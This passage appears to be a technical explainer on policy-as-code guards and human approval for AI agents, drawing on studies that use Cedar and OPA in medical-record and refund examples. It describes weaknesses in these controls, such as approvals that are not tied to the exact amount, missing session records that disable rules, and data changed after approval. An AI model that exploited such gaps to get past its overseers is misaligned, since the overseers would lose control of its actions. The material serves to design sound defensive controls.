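*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* gives some idea of how often session history matters for an agent that works with medical records. Its source was a synthetic policy of 88 rules from an earlier study by Hong and colleagues, who had coded 23 of them by hand.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a largely automatic translation into Cedar. A program generated a schema from the tools' descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the policies. Cedar's tools checked the policies for syntax errors, schema mismatches and contradictions, and the model could try again up to three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the policies matched the original text.

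The published set has one permit for everything and 39 forbids, in three tiers:

| What the rule tests | Number of forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments as one piece of text | 5 | the stated purpose must be patient care |
| Individual arguments with types | 21 | a query may ask for at most 50 results |
| Session history | 13 | the user must confirm before the agent writes to a record |

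Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed many of the typed rules from the code of an existing tool server. Of the 19 forbid rules that came from the written policy, 12 need session history.

For those rules, Python code examines the conversation before each request and sets fields such as `user_specified_urgency`, and Cedar only tests whether the field is true. The code sets that field by searching for words such as "rush" and "asap", so Cedar's solver can't prove that the rule does what its author wanted. If the session record is missing, 11 of the 13 rules don't apply, and the general permit would let the agent open a second patient's record, for example. The other two rules, which require confirmation of writes and of an allergy check, block the call.

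The researchers left out rules about what the agent tells people, such as requiring it to summarise records instead of pasting them in full, or to check before claiming success. Such rules would need a classifier to judge the agent's text.

The study tested the policies by replaying recorded runs through Cedar. Across three versions of the tools, Cedar blocked all 99 adversarial runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. It also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs with an attempted write. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked the remaining six as well, though the study presents these figures as evidence of broad coverage. Two overlapping rules that block a write until the user has confirmed it applied most often, at 416 times each, presumably because the recordings contained no suitable confirmations.

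Two other rules conflict. One, copied from the tool server, requires any stated priority for a service request to be "stat" (immediate). The other forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine request can therefore pass only if it omits the priority. The replay shows that Cedar can enforce rules like these, but it doesn't show that the agent could still do its job under them.

### Where to put the approval rule

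The medical agent needed a person's confirmation before every write, and the shop needs one for large refunds. There are three main ways to express this requirement.

With **a structured Rego result**, the policy returns "escalate" or "ask" as a value, as in the running-total policy above. This needs only one query, and the result can include a message for the reviewer. But the guard must handle every value, and should treat any it doesn't recognise as a denial. Microsoft says that in ACS, an "escalate" verdict also blocks the call if no approval service is available.

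**A second Cedar request.** The guard can resend a denied request with `approved` set to true. An annotation on the forbid policy that requires approval, such as `@approver("supervisor")`, can specify who should approve. Cedar's first response to the $250 refund identifies that policy, so the guard can look up the approver, but it must still send the second request before contacting the supervisor.

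**A local rule** in the guard can turn the backend's "allow" into "require approval". Adaptive's *Governance & observability* describes a product that does this with local rules and an external OPA server, applying the more restrictive verdict. The reviewer sees the exact command and the rule that held it. Microsoft's toolkit has a second YAML format for local rules, separate from the one discussed earlier. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* uses this format's `require_approval` action to pause an agent. With a local rule, the backend needs no third verdict, but other teams' guards won't apply the rule.

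A threshold that applies to all of a company's agents therefore belongs in the central policy, in whatever form the policy language allows. A local rule is enough for a check on one team's tool.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a guard that sends any call without a matching rule to a human reviewer. The guard also sends an otherwise allowed call for review if required evidence, such as an approved change record, is missing or out of date. In the shop, a call to a new tool with no matching rule, such as `issue_voucher`, would go to a supervisor instead of failing.

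In 60,000 synthetic cases, this guard never allowed a call that was disallowed in the researchers' answer key. In a separate test with 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, it was more cautious than the two people who labelled them, and the language model Gemma 4 31B's decisions matched their labels more closely. Unnecessary reviews cause delays, and Microsoft also warns that asking people to approve consequential actions scales poorly and makes them less vigilant.

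### What an approval covers

A supervisor may take an hour to approve the $250 refund. In that time the agent could change the amount, the company could lower its limit, or another refund could go out to the same customer.

The approval request has to identify the call precisely. In one of Microsoft's tutorials, an agent asks to transfer $5,000, and the request contains the agent's ID, the action `transfer_funds` and a plain-text reason, which is the only place the amount appears. If a guard compared just the ID and the action, the approval would also cover a transfer of $50,000.

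Agenra ties each approval to the exact operation, arguments and stored values. If the agent recomputes a summary, it needs a new approval even if the text is identical, because the new text has a different identity. Each approval covers one attempt, even if the tool fails.

Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, extend the idea to policies and data. Their specification, EBL-Core, separates the decision from the authority to act on it:

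1. The agent proposes a call with every parameter filled in.
2. A root policy and an operational policy must both permit it, and all the evidence they require must be valid. The operational policy can add requirements but can't remove any from the root policy.
3. The system records the decision with fingerprints of the call, the evidence and the context, along with the policy versions and the time.
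4. It issues a grant for that call alone.
5. Just before the tool runs, it checks the grant against current conditions and marks it as used.

The second step applies the strictest-wins rule, with the shop's central policy as the root and its local rules as the operational policy. The last step deals with the hour's delay. If the call has changed, the system refuses the grant, and if a relevant policy or fact has changed, it refuses the call or makes a new decision.

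Wu and colleagues built a small version for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. The test system held the grants in memory, so the result doesn't cover a database shared by several servers. The researchers also state that EBL-Core can't show that the request reflects what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, or that no other route to the tool exists.

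*Beyond Policy Engines*, from the same company, points out that an allow from OPA doesn't prove that OPA had all the policies it should have had. If the payments department's policy denies a refund but the deployment loads only the company's policy, OPA correctly allows the refund under the policy it was given. The paper proposes an independent list of required policies and a separate check that compares it with the policies OPA used. The check also compares the approved target with the actual one, so an approval to remove one member of a group can't be used to remove another.

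The paper reports 144 test records with OPA and Cedar. Of these, 111 met expectations and 24 stopped before reaching an engine, as intended. Only six of the 111 ended with the action admitted, so the tests mostly cover refusals. A later review found that a payment request could still be admitted after a required field, the target member, was deleted. The separately written reference program had the same defect, so comparing the two hadn't exposed it. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary policy service with a carefully written wrapper could do the same job.

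Neither paper tests its design in a working business, but the shop can apply their main ideas with a few lines in its guard:

```
with lock(customer):
    if approval.used or approval.expired:
        refuse()
    if fingerprint(call) != approval.fingerprint:
        refuse()
    verdict = evaluate(call, current_snapshot(customer))
    if verdict not in ("allow", "escalate"):
        refuse()
    approval.used = True
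    add_to_total(customer, call.amount)
run(call)
```

Here `refuse()` ends the attempt. An "escalate" verdict is acceptable because a supervisor has already approved the call. The fingerprint catches a changed amount, and the new evaluation catches a lowered limit. If two $300 refunds were waiting for approval at the same time, the new evaluation also catches the second, because it would bring the total to $600.

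A new policy version doesn't have to cancel the approval. If it did, correcting a rule about reading tickets would send every pending refund back to a supervisor. It's enough to evaluate the call again under the current policy, unless the approval rule itself has changed. If the company now requires a manager to approve refunds over $200, for example, a supervisor's earlier approval of such a refund shouldn't count.

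The guard can't detect a change in data it doesn't receive. If the refund tool looks up the customer's bank account when it runs, someone could change the account details after the supervisor approves the payment. The approval covers the account only if the account is included in the tool's arguments or the fingerprint, and the tool pays into that account without looking it up again.
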